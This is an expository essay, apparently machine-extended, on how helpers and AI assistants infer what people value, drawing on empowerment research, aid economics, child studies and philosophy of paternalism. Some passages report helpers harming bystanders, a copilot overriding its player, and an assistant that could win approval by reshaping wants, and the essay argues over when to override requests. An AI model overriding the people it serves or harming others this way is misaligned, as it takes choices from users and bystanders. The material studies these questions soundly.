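The paper proves that this single round gives the best possible strategies for the whole game under two conditions. Every goal must have its own signals, meaning actions that are best for that goal and no other, and using these signals must not make the task harder. The result also assumes both players reason perfectly. When one action is best for several goals, the robot learns only part of what it needs, and the theorem doesn't apply.

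The assumption that the helpee reasons perfectly matters even in the block example. If she expects a much more reliable literal robot, with β at 10, the difference between her two choices for the second goal shrinks from 0.44 points to about 0.003. A perfect reasoner would still act on that difference, but a real person might place the block at the side half the time. The paper tested its method by calculation on the block task, without human participants.

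### If people do not teach as expected

That paper acknowledges an objection from earlier work on AI alignment, that a pragmatic robot may depend more heavily on correct assumptions about people. The block example shows how serious this could be. Suppose the robot's starting probabilities are right, so 80% of people want one block at the side and one on top. People who don't think about what the robot will infer choose each placement half the time.

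| How people choose | Wrong shape with a literal robot | Wrong shape with a pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore what the robot will infer | 20% | 40% |
| They choose the informative block | 20% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot therefore makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of people choose informatively.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its assumptions about them are wrong. Someone who gets the wrong shape from it can place the other block next time. With the literal robot, the 20% who want both blocks at the side have no move that gets them this. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot for repeated use, but it doesn't help a person who has only one try and doesn't know how the robot reasons.

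People may also teach without instruction, as the helpees in Kumar and Steyvers's block game perhaps did with their first moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help a robot learn quickly. A robot could reduce the risk by announcing which shape it is about to make, as the neighbour did with the attic.

### Learning to understand each other

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' paper, also from July 2026, examines how two players could develop a shared understanding through practice. In each round the helpee has a preference and takes an action. The helper sees the action but not the preference, and then responds. Both then learn their shared reward, a number between 0 and 1. If the woman sometimes taps the box once and sometimes twice, for example, the neighbour could learn what each signal means from how well his responses turn out.

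The standard of comparison is the best fixed pair of rules the two could have chosen with hindsight. One rule sets the helpee's action for each preference, and the other sets the helper's response to each action. Even a small game with ten preferences, four actions for the helpee and five for the helper has 4¹⁰ × 5⁴, or about 655 million, such pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking them all by searching only the helper's rules, since the helpee's best reply to any one of them is easy to find. They then use known methods for problems in which each added option brings a diminishing benefit.

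Their main theorem gives learning methods for both players that run in reasonable time and eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual results may be much better. They also prove that no reasonably fast method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same.

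The total shortfall from the 63% mark grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. If we ignore constants and slower-growing factors, that averages at most 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the helpee signal a change of plan, the total grows only as √T and the average falls to 0.01. Even a little prior agreement can therefore greatly reduce trial and error.

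The helper's part is fairly realistic, because the helper needs to know only its own options, the helpee's actions and the reward after each round. The helpee's part is less realistic, because she has to run a particular algorithm that simulates a planner choosing for both of them, and few people would do that. Preferences may change from one round to the next, but the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the woman came to want the box in the attic because the neighbour kept taking it there.

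## Helping without knowing the other's values

A helper who meets someone only once has no time for trial and error, and may have no way to ask. Suppose a man wants to do something for a family who will move in next door tomorrow. He has never met them, but he can shovel the snow off their path, because they will need to reach the front door whatever they plan to do inside. His reasoning has three steps:

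1. Most goals need some of the same means, such as time, money, health and a clear path.
2. Giving people more of those means serves most of the goals they might have.
3. So a helper who doesn't know someone's goals can still help.

The neighbour who opened the shared door knew that the box was for either the attic or the kitchen, but this helper has no list of possible goals to work from.

### Testing the argument

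Philosophers have long claimed that most goals need the same means. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called rights, opportunities and income "primary goods" because people can use them whatever their plans in life. Mathematical work by Alexander Turner and others, cited in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), gives the claim some support by suggesting that most reward functions favour having more choices later. But "most" here means most of the reward functions that someone could write down, and people's actual wants are a small and unusual selection of these.

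Suppose a helper can open only one of two doors in a house. The first leads to nine rooms and the second only to the garden. Opening the first lets the owner reach nine of the ten places she might go. But if she is a keen gardener and eight of her ten trips are to the garden, opening the second helps her more.

The claim that common means serve most goals is weaker, because people differ in what they can do with the same means. Amartya Sen raised this objection to Rawls in *Equality of What?* (1980). Clearing the snow from three steps does little for a new neighbour who uses a wheelchair. Some people also care about how they reach a goal, like a hiker who would rather walk than accept a lift.

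The conclusion is true if it means only that such a helper can do some good on average, but it doesn't follow that he can do as much as someone better informed. In the box example, opening the door saved two minutes, while carrying the box to the right room saved six. The man with the shovel also isn't really ignorant of other people's values, since he knows that people dislike wading through snow.

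### Counting what someone can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, turned the argument into a way of training artificial helpers. Their helper earns its reward by giving another agent more choice, and never learns what that agent wants. They tried three measures of choice:

- discrete choice, the number of states the other agent can reach within a fixed number of steps;
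- entropic choice, the entropy of the state it will be in after that many steps, given how it usually behaves;
- immediate choice, the entropy of its next action, which is quicker to compute.

The measures can disagree. If a woman can go through either of two open doors, she has two states to choose from, however often she picks each door. The entropy is 1 bit if she picks each door half the time, but 0.47 bits if she picks the attic door 90% of the time, because an option she seldom takes adds little. So someone who has made up her mind scores low on the two entropy measures, even if she has everything she needs.

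The researchers tested their helpers in a grid world where helping could mean opening a door, a foraging game, and a game of tag where the helper could protect another player from its pursuers. In each, the other agent's success depended on help. For comparison, they trained other helpers by rewarding them directly for that success. The helpers trained only to increase the other agent's choices did about as well, and sometimes better. They may have sometimes done better because changes in an agent's choices give a learning program feedback at every step, while success may come rarely.

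These results support the argument in settings where the main obstacle to any goal is a shut door or a pursuer. They provide little evidence about settings where different goals need different help.

### Empowerment

Having many possible futures is not the same as controlling which one happens. If a lift stops at one of two floors at random, whatever button the passenger presses, she may end up in either place but has no say in it. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, counts only the differences an agent's own actions make:

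empowerment = maximum of [H(final state) − H(final state | actions)]

Here H is entropy, and the second term is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once we know the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For the passenger, both terms are 1 bit, so her empowerment is 0. If the buttons worked, the second term would be 0 and her empowerment would be 1 bit. When actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment.

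In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained helpers to raise a person's empowerment. They illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors, one of which is too small for the person and two of which lead to the same place. Opening the small door doesn't raise the person's empowerment, and opening both doors to the same place raises it no more than opening one.

In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a goal on a grid. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

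| What the helper does | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from every possible square | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

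Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no further evidence about the goal, so the two stayed stuck. A helper that raised the person's empowerment never got stuck this way, but in the centre it took about two and a half times as many steps as a helper that knew the goal.

Twenty people played a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could not see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how spread out their endpoints were. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained to increase this spread and 17% of the time with one that was not. They also rated the first copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). But training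 rewarded both copilots for landing in the right place, so they were not ignorant of the players' goals in the way the argument requires.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that copes with larger problems. It uses effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually tends to take, not of the best actions available. Their main theorem connects this with what the person gets out of the help:

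√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β is the rationality parameter and e is about 2.718. For a given β, raising effective empowerment raises the lower bound on the average reward. The theorem assumes that the person could reach every state and that the helper looks far enough ahead. It also averages over all possible patterns of reward with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that people are as likely to want to be in a cupboard as at home. The claim about "most goals" has the same weakness, but here the assumption is explicit.

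They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitates human players as the cook.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Spread of outcomes, as in *AvE* | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen. In one run, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. However, the helper that inferred rewards was only slightly better than a random one in the first kitchen, about as good in the second and much worse in the third. The comparison therefore shows that effective empowerment is better than reward inference that works badly. Myers and colleagues didn't test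 the method with real people.

### Cash instead of goods

Charities and governments face a similar choice. They have to judge what a household needs if they send rice, whereas the household can decide for itself if it gets money. In the textbook account, cash is at least as good for the recipient as goods of the same price. Suppose a household gets 20 kilos of rice worth $1 a kilo. If it would have bought 25 kilos anyway, the rice saves it $20 and is as good as cash. If it would have bought only 12, it has 8 kilos too many. If it sells those for 60 cents a kilo, it gets $4.80 and is $3.20 worse off than with cash.

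Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, found evidence of such a loss in a refugee settlement in Kenya. Some refugees received monthly transfers that they could spend only on food, while others could spend theirs freely. The theory predicts that people in the restricted group will buy less of other things, or resell food at a loss to pay for them. The data fitted these predictions, and the restriction made its recipients worse off.

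Recipients don't all prefer cash, though. In an experiment in Maharashtra, India, researchers offered people on low incomes either a fixed quantity of free rice or various amounts of cash. The amount at which someone switches to cash shows what the rice is worth to that person. The choices were real, as an article in The Wire stresses, whereas earlier surveys that found a preference for food had asked about hypothetical ones. According to Ideas for India's *In-kind transfers* (2024), women with more bargaining power at home were more likely to choose cash. One explanation is that other members of the household can take control of money more easily than rice. Cash may then give a woman with little say over spending fewer options than rice does.

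Which kind of aid looks better also depends on what researchers measure. *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (2015) reports that in Niger, households randomly assigned food baskets improved their food consumption more than those assigned cash. The baskets may not have been better by the recipients' own standards, because households with cash may have wanted something else more than extra food. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash transfers that cost the same, $124 per household. Neither improved the main outcomes for children within a year, but the cash raised household consumption significantly more.

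Economists sometimes prefer giving goods to giving cash, for several reasons. One is paternalism, which means overriding the recipient's choice for the recipient's own good. For example, a donor may worry that people will spend cash on alcohol or gambling. Some goods, such as schooling, also benefit others, so families who consider only themselves may buy too little of them. And delivering food to a remote village increases the supply there, which can lower prices for everyone who buys food, whereas cash increases demand. Giving food for paternalistic reasons has no effect if the household would have bought that much food anyway. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha 2012) found this in a Mexican programme, where food parcels didn't distort total food consumption, although each contained ten particular foods that a household might not have chosen.

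### When more options do harm

An extra option never makes an ideal chooser worse off, because she can ignore it if she doesn't want it, but real people have to spend time thinking about their options. Suppose a guest takes five seconds to consider each kind of tea, and one more kind has a 1% chance of pleasing her enough to be worth a minute of her time. Considering it takes her five seconds, but the average benefit is worth only 0.6 seconds. A helper can reduce this burden by suggesting one tea and mentioning that there are others.

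Temptation is harder to deal with. A man giving up smoking may be better off if nobody leaves cigarettes on the table. He can ask his friends to keep theirs out of sight, but a friend who agrees has learned something about his values and is acting on it.

Increasing options can also delay someone who needs only one of them. Suppose a woman is waiting in a hall with three closed doors. One leads to four rooms, another to three, and the last only to the attic, where she wants to go. The neighbour needs a minute to open each door and starts with the doors that lead to the most places, so she waits three minutes for the attic door instead of one.

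| Minutes passed | Door just opened | Places she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four rooms | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 2 | Three rooms | 8 | 3.0 bits |
| 3 | Attic | 9 | 3.2 bits |

She leaves after three minutes instead of one. The neighbour's rule makes sense if all eight rooms are equally likely, because his order would then keep her waiting 1.6 minutes on average, compared with 2.25 if he started with the attic and then opened the door to the four rooms. But if he thinks the attic has more than a 4 in 11 chance of being her destination, and the other seven rooms are equally likely, he should start with the attic. So a fairly weak clue to her goal is enough to make maximizing her options the wrong policy.

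A helper might even keep the attic shut. Suppose each room is one step from the hall, and the helper adds up the empowerment that the person being helped has over her next step each minute. In the attic she can only stay or go back to the hall, which is 1 bit. In the hall, with the other two doors open, she has 3 bits. Ten minutes of waiting in the hall then count for 30 bits, and ten minutes in the attic for only 10.

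Looking further ahead solves this case, because she can reach any room from the attic within two steps. It doesn't solve cases where reaching the goal permanently closes off other options. Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, preventing the spacecraft from landing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday, though nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having the child.

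One reply is to give empowerment only a small weight, as the successful copilot did. Du and colleagues also propose combining it with goal inference. A helper could act on its best guess about the goal and switch to raising empowerment if the person gets stuck, which would have freed the simulated people waiting beside a block. This is a sensible use of the argument from common means, but it makes empowerment a fallback for when the helper doesn't know enough about the goal.

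### Other people's options

Giving one person more options can take them from someone else. Yang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team with fewer times to meet. They studied this effect on a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each moved towards their own goals, while a helper worked only for the user. The helper had learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and serve it.

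The researchers say a helper disempowers the bystander if it leaves them with less empowerment than a helper acting at random would. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of helper.

| What the helper can do | Bystander disempowered, raising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
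| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Bystanders often lost out under both methods, and the methods differed reliably only for helpers that could move any box. When it could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring helper repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving near the user. The empowerment helper had less reason to do this, perhaps because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. So any helper that counts only one person's good risks this harm, and ignoring goals made it no worse here.

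The comparison with a random helper makes some of these figures hard to interpret. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained helper left it there because the user had no use for that corner. A random helper would sometimes have moved the box by accident. By this standard the trained helper disempowered the bystander, even though the bystander would also have been trapped without any helper.

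As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained a helper to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment helper had disempowered the bystander, the new helper increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts, and even weighting them equally is a moral choice.

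### Which options count

Before a helper can count someone's options, somebody has to decide which differences between futures matter. Fifty shades of white paint count as fifty options, but most people would give them all up to have a front door that opens. Du and colleagues counted two futures in their grid as different if the blocks ended up in different places, even when the person was in the same place. In the landing game they counted only where the spacecraft ended up, so arriving at the same spot with plenty of fuel or with none would have counted as the same future. Both choices are reasonable for the task, but they depend on assumptions about what a person in that position cares about.

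Effective empowerment avoids part of this problem by using the person's own behaviour to decide which futures carry the most weight. But this again treats behaviour as evidence about values, and that evidence can mislead. If a woman never uses a path because she thinks brambles block it, her behaviour would give little sign that clearing it could matter to her.

Cash has a similar limit, since it gives people only the options that someone nearby is selling. A family with money but no clinic within a day's walk can't buy a vaccination, so a donor who chooses cash assumes that what the family lacks is for sale. Checking whether a clinic is nearby is much easier than finding out how each family weighs health against school fees. Likewise, the man with the shovel needs to know only that his new neighbours will come in by the front path.

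## What a person really values: requests, wants and interests

Nobody had asked the man with the shovel for anything, but other helpers have to decide whether to do what someone has asked. Suppose a man tells a friend in January that he has resolved to stop smoking. Three weeks later, after a bad day at work, he asks her to fetch him a packet of cigarettes. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers*, the psychologist Alia Martin gives a similar example of someone who refuses a friend a cigarette because refusing seems better for the friend's long-term goals.

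The smoker's friend wants to serve what he really values, but that could mean any of five things:

- what he asks for, which is the packet;
- what he wants now, which may be only relief from the craving;
- what he would want if informed, meaning if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well;
- what he endorses on reflection, meaning the wants he stands by when he calmly considers which of them should win;
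- what is good for him, whether or not he wants it.

Most requests match what the person wants and what is in his interest. A thirsty man who asks for water also wants it, would still want it if he knew more, and is better off with it. Requests, wants and interests don't all agree for a smoker who has tried to stop, and they disagree in a different way for one who has never tried.

| Meaning | A man trying to stop | A man content to smoke |
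|---|---|---|
| Asks for | Cigarettes | Cigarettes |
| Wants now | Relief, which nicotine gum might give | The pleasure of smoking |
| Would want if informed | Unclear, since he already knows the risks | Cigarettes, if he really has understood the risks |
| Endorses on reflection | Stopping | Smoking |
| Good for him | Not smoking | Not smoking, as far as his health goes |

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes someone like the first man, an "unwilling addict" who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that want. More facts would not help him, because the conflict is between two of his own wants. The second man's wants conflict only with his health, so a friend who refuses him has to rely on her view of his good over his own.

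### Correcting the means

Requests also go wrong simply because people ask for things that won't do the job. Martin and Olson (2013), in *When Kids Know Better*, tested how three-year-olds respond to such requests. An adult pointed to one of two similar objects and said what she needed it for. For example, she might want a cup to pour water into but point to one with a hole in the bottom, when an intact cup was also within the child's reach.

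In the first study, the 19 children handed over the requested object on 97.4% of trials when it worked, but on only 31.6% when it did not (BPS Research Digest, 2013). They usually gave the working one instead and often explained why.

Two further studies ruled out the explanation that children simply prefer intact objects. When the adult wanted to throw things in the bin, children tended to hand over whatever she asked for, broken or not. When she wanted a cup for cutting circles in play dough, they gave her the one with the hole, which would work just as well.

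Even younger children can do something similar. In *What you really want*, Anderson and Martin (2023) showed 40 two-year-olds a tube that played music when someone dropped a block into it. Red blocks lay in a clear container and green ones in a closed, opaque box. A woman who could see only the red blocks came in and asked for "the block" so that she could play a song. Toddlers gave her a red block if both colours made the tube play music, but fetched a green one if only the green blocks did.

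In all these cases, the helper corrects the means but keeps the person's goal. The woman got the music she wanted. In Bridgers and Gweon's terms, the child accepted her goal and made a better inference than she did about the means.

If the adult can see that an object has a fault and asks for it anyway, she may have a reason, so her request should count for more than one made in ignorance. Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, found that children did not give such requests more weight. An adult needed a long stick to get a marble out of a box but reached for a short one. In the control, she only had to put a stick in a bucket, so either would do. For half of the 40 children, covers made the two sticks look about the same length from the adult's side.

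| Who helped | Gave the long stick when she needed it | Gave the long stick in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Children, when the adult could also see both lengths | 78% | 38% |
| Children, when only they could see the difference | 33% | 35% |
| Eight chimpanzees, in a similar task with straws | 49% | 53% |

The children corrected the adult when she could see the sticks, and mostly gave her what she reached for when she could not see them. Hepach and colleagues had considered that covers might make children doubt their own view of the scene, which would explain the result. But with the broken cup, children sometimes do correct an adult who cannot see the fault, so the covers may have confused the children.

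The paper's title also slightly overstates what the chimpanzees did. When another chimpanzee reached for the short straw, they chose about equally between the two straws, so they neither corrected the request nor followed it.

### Correcting the ends

A helper can also reject what the other person is trying to achieve. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016), in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, explain the difference with a lighter. If a friend asks for a lighter that doesn't work to light a candle, bringing one that works is at most mildly paternalistic. If a child asks for a working lighter to play with and an adult offers a toy instead, the adult is strongly paternalistic, because the child has never said that avoiding burns matters more than trying the lighter.

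The experiments tested 100 five-year-olds, 20 in each version. Each child saw a boy called Benjamin (or a girl called Simone) on a screen, apparently live from another room, and heard him ask for a particular snack. For some children, Benjamin's mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him sick, and he agreed. For the others, she mentioned only that he had been sick. The child then chose one of two snacks to send him.

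| What Benjamin asked for | Other snack | Did chocolate make him sick? | Children who sent chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Not mentioned | 15 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Not mentioned | 17 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Carrots | Chocolate | Not mentioned | 5 of 20 |

Most children overrode the request when they had fruit snacks to offer, but not when they had only carrots. Nearly all of them remembered what Benjamin had asked for. The last row shows that they were not just sending their own favorite snack.

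A child who weighed Benjamin's pleasure against his sickness would act this way. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to him, fruit snacks 7 and carrots 2, and getting sick from the chocolate takes away 5. That leaves chocolate worth 5, so fruit snacks are better for him and carrots are worse. Martin and colleagues suggest that a more serious illness might lead children to send even carrots.

But the children may have thought Benjamin was choosing badly by his own standards, since he presumably dislikes being sick. In that case, they weren't correcting his ends. Their explanations don't settle this, because only 4 of the 15 who sent fruit snacks instead of chocolate mentioned that he might get sick. The same doubt applies to the lighter, because a child who wants to play with it doesn't want to burn himself either. To fully override someone's ends, a helper would have to refuse the man who knows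 the risks of smoking and is content to smoke.

### The argument for overriding

The smoker's friend could defend a refusal like this:

1. Helping someone means serving what that person values.
2. A request is only evidence of what the person values.
3. A helper sometimes has better evidence than the request.
4. So a helper should sometimes do something other than what the person asks.

Suppose that before he asks, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he has changed his mind about stopping. If he has, there is a 90% chance that he would ask for cigarettes on such an evening. If he has not, there is still a 30% chance that he would ask in a weak moment. By Bayes' rule, his request raises her estimate that he has changed his mind to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%.

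Fetching the packet is worth 4 to him if he has changed his mind and −10 if he has not. Refusing is worth −2 if he has changed his mind, because he has to walk to the shop himself, and 0 if he has not. On average, fetching is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 10 = −6.5 and refusing is worth −0.5, so she should refuse.

She should not treat every request this way, though. Suppose he asks calmly after breakfast, when there would be only a 2% chance of him asking if he still wanted to stop. The chance that he has changed his mind is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.018), or 83%. That is above the break-even point of 62.5%, so she should fetch the packet.

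The conclusion is hard to deny for a cup with a hole in it, but for the smoker, each of the three premises faces a serious objection.

### What he would want if he knew more

The premise that helping serves what someone values is unclear, because "values" could have any of the five meanings. If it means whatever he wants most at that moment, the friend has no grounds for refusing a cigarette to a man who craves one. She needs a more demanding meaning, and philosophers have often proposed informed preference.

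Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie and his situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what the second Lonnie would want him to want, in this case clear liquids. This can differ from what the second Lonnie would want for himself. For example, a perfectly informed version of a smoker, with no cravings, would have no use for nicotine gum but might want the actual smoker to have some.

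Nobody can consult such an adviser, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may be no such person even in theory. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences change how other experiences feel, so nobody could take in every life and judge them all fairly. Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that all that information might change someone so much that the ordinary person would have no reason to care what the informed one thinks.

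These objections matter less when only one fact is missing. The friend can work out that Lonnie would leave the milk alone if he knew he was dehydrated, without having to imagine an all-knowing version of him. She can tell him and see whether he changes his mind, so she has no need to override him.

A helper may have to act first when there is no time to tell someone about a danger. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a person is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may pull him back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. Mill thought that an adult in his right mind who knows about the danger should usually decide for himself whether to take the risk.

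The smoker already knows that cigarettes are dangerous, so his friend can appeal instead to the choice he endorses on reflection. She has unusually good evidence of that choice because he told her about it in January.

### When a request is more than evidence

In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that loving someone means sharing in the ends they have chosen, and giving weight to the fact that they chose them, more than it means promoting their welfare. On this view, a request is more than evidence of what someone values, so a helper who already knows what they value still can't ignore it.

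Daniel Groll makes a related argument about respect in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). A doctor might accept a patient's refusal of an operation because operating anyway would upset the patient too much to be worth it. The patient gets the right result, but the doctor has treated the refusal as one consideration among others about the patient's good. Groll thinks a competent patient's decision should settle the matter rather than just carry a lot of weight.

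This seems right about ends, and it explains why the man who is content to smoke could object to a lecture even from someone who knew better than he did what was good for him. It applies much less to means. The woman who asked for the broken cup had authority over whether she wanted water, but not over whether the cup could hold it.

The smoker's case is also hard to settle by appeal to authority, because he has made two decisions. If he told his friend in January not to fetch him cigarettes whatever he said later, her refusal follows one instruction and goes against another. She could reasonably say that the January decision was more considered, but people can change their minds, and a calmly made resolution doesn't bind someone forever. If he still wants the packet after a night's sleep, the old instruction seems to have no authority left.

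His request also leaves her free to say no. She may refuse because she is tired or doesn't want any part in it. If she refuses in order to protect him, many people would call that paternalism, but he can still go to the shop himself. If she falsely says the shop is closed or hides his wallet, she takes the decision away from him. The argument for overriding justifies refusing in order to protect him much more easily than it justifies the lie, although both might have the same effect on how much he smokes.

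### Helpers who think they know better

Helpers sometimes have better evidence of what a person values than the person's request, but they may also believe they do when they don't. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied people who could limit a stranger's choices without gaining anything by it.

The 303 participants, called Choice Architects, took part in sessions at a laboratory in Cologne. Each saw menus of three options and decided which of them a future participant could choose from. Each option consisted of a payment on the day and a payment six months later, and the more an option paid on the day, the less it paid in total.

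| Paid on the day | Paid in six months | Architects who removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 4.3% |
| €2 | €12 | 8.3% |
| €4 | €2 | 38.9% |

The Architects could express an opinion without removing an option, by sending a message or attaching a warning. Removing an option also could not save the Chooser, a future participant, from temptation, because the Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that was. Even so, across the four main menus, Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, and only 38.3% of them never removed anything.

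They mostly meant well. When they could raise another participant's payment at no cost to themselves, 86.3% did, and those who imposed stricter limits also thought that limits did more good. They also gave some weight to the Choosers' own views, demanding much more patience from people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than from people who were content to be impatient.

Ambuehl and colleagues tested two explanations of how Architects decided what was good for others. The Architects might have tried to save people from a mistake they made themselves, as a smoker who wishes he could stop might keep cigarettes from a friend. If so, the less patient Architects would have imposed more patience on others. Or they might have held others to their own preferences, as a lifelong non-smoker might. The more patient Architects imposed more patience, which supported the second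 explanation.

Architects also misjudged what Choosers would do. When they predicted the choices of ten earlier participants who had faced no restrictions, they wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did. Patient Architects imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to affect about the same share of people. The two groups could not both be right, because all the Choosers came from the same pool.

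The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. Lighter drinkers, for example, were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes somewhere else.

This is a strong reason to distrust a helper's confidence, but it doesn't show that the limits were bad for anyone. An Architect can misjudge how many people would choose €4 now and €2 later and still be right that most of them would regret it. The Architects also knew almost nothing about the Choosers, whereas the smoker has told his friend about his resolution. If she has never smoked, though, she should consider whether she would trust a resolution to start smoking as much.

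### Strong wants and strong claims

A helper may know exactly how much someone wants something and still have no strong reason to provide it. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but according to Scanlon, his claim to other people's help in building it is not as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

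Suppose a helper has one free hour. Helping with the monument would raise the builder's utility by 20, and helping a hungry neighbour find a meal would raise the neighbour's by 12, assuming the two utilities can be compared. A helper who maximized total utility would help with the monument. On Scanlon's view, the meal should usually come first, because people who disagree about religion can still agree that hunger is urgent.

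The helper leaves the builder free to carry on with his monument, so this is not paternalism. Scanlon was concerned with what people can claim from one another and from institutions, so his view allows a fellow believer to spend every weekend hauling stone. Similarly, the smoker's craving may be his strongest want all week, but its strength gives his friend little reason to drive across town at midnight. If he had chest pains, she would have a very good reason to drive him to a doctor, even if he only mildly wanted to go.

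### Values that form in choosing

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the smoker values, even if his friend can't be sure of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and more general values, often when they face a choice, so preferences are not basic facts about a person and can depend on the situation and change over time. The man who asks for cigarettes at night and regrets it in the morning may have no settled ranking of smoking and stopping that either moment could reveal.

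Some values may also have no common scale. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her sister. If the two were exactly equal to her, an extra £100 a year would tip her towards the job. If the money doesn't tip her, she doesn't value the two equally, and no pair of numbers can represent how she compares them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws a strong conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's work on such conflicts, which is that a system that looks for the correct weights will fail because there are none.

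That may be true of the woman's decision, but it needn't be true of every decision. She would rather have the job at a higher salary than at a lower one, and a friend can help her negotiate without knowing how she weighs the job against her sister. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise allow that learning a single reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. The neighbour with the box had such a task, since he only had to compare minutes.

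People also build their preferences out of concerns they already have. The smoker feared lung disease and disliked breaking promises to himself before he asked for the packet. His friend can appeal to those concerns even if the smoker has not yet decided how much they should count tonight.

A harder problem is that her answer may help shape what he values. If she fetches the packet, he may give up trying and be glad she didn't make a fuss. If she refuses, he may get through the evening and be glad of that. His later approval can't show which choice was right, because either could produce it. A helper who aimed only for approval could even get it by changing what someone wants.

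Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to match one person's preferences. This gives a reason to condemn manipulation even when it leaves the user satisfied. But knowing the user's values remains just as important, because an assistant that kept bringing people things they had no use for would not be a good one by any plausible standard.

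### Rules for AI assistants

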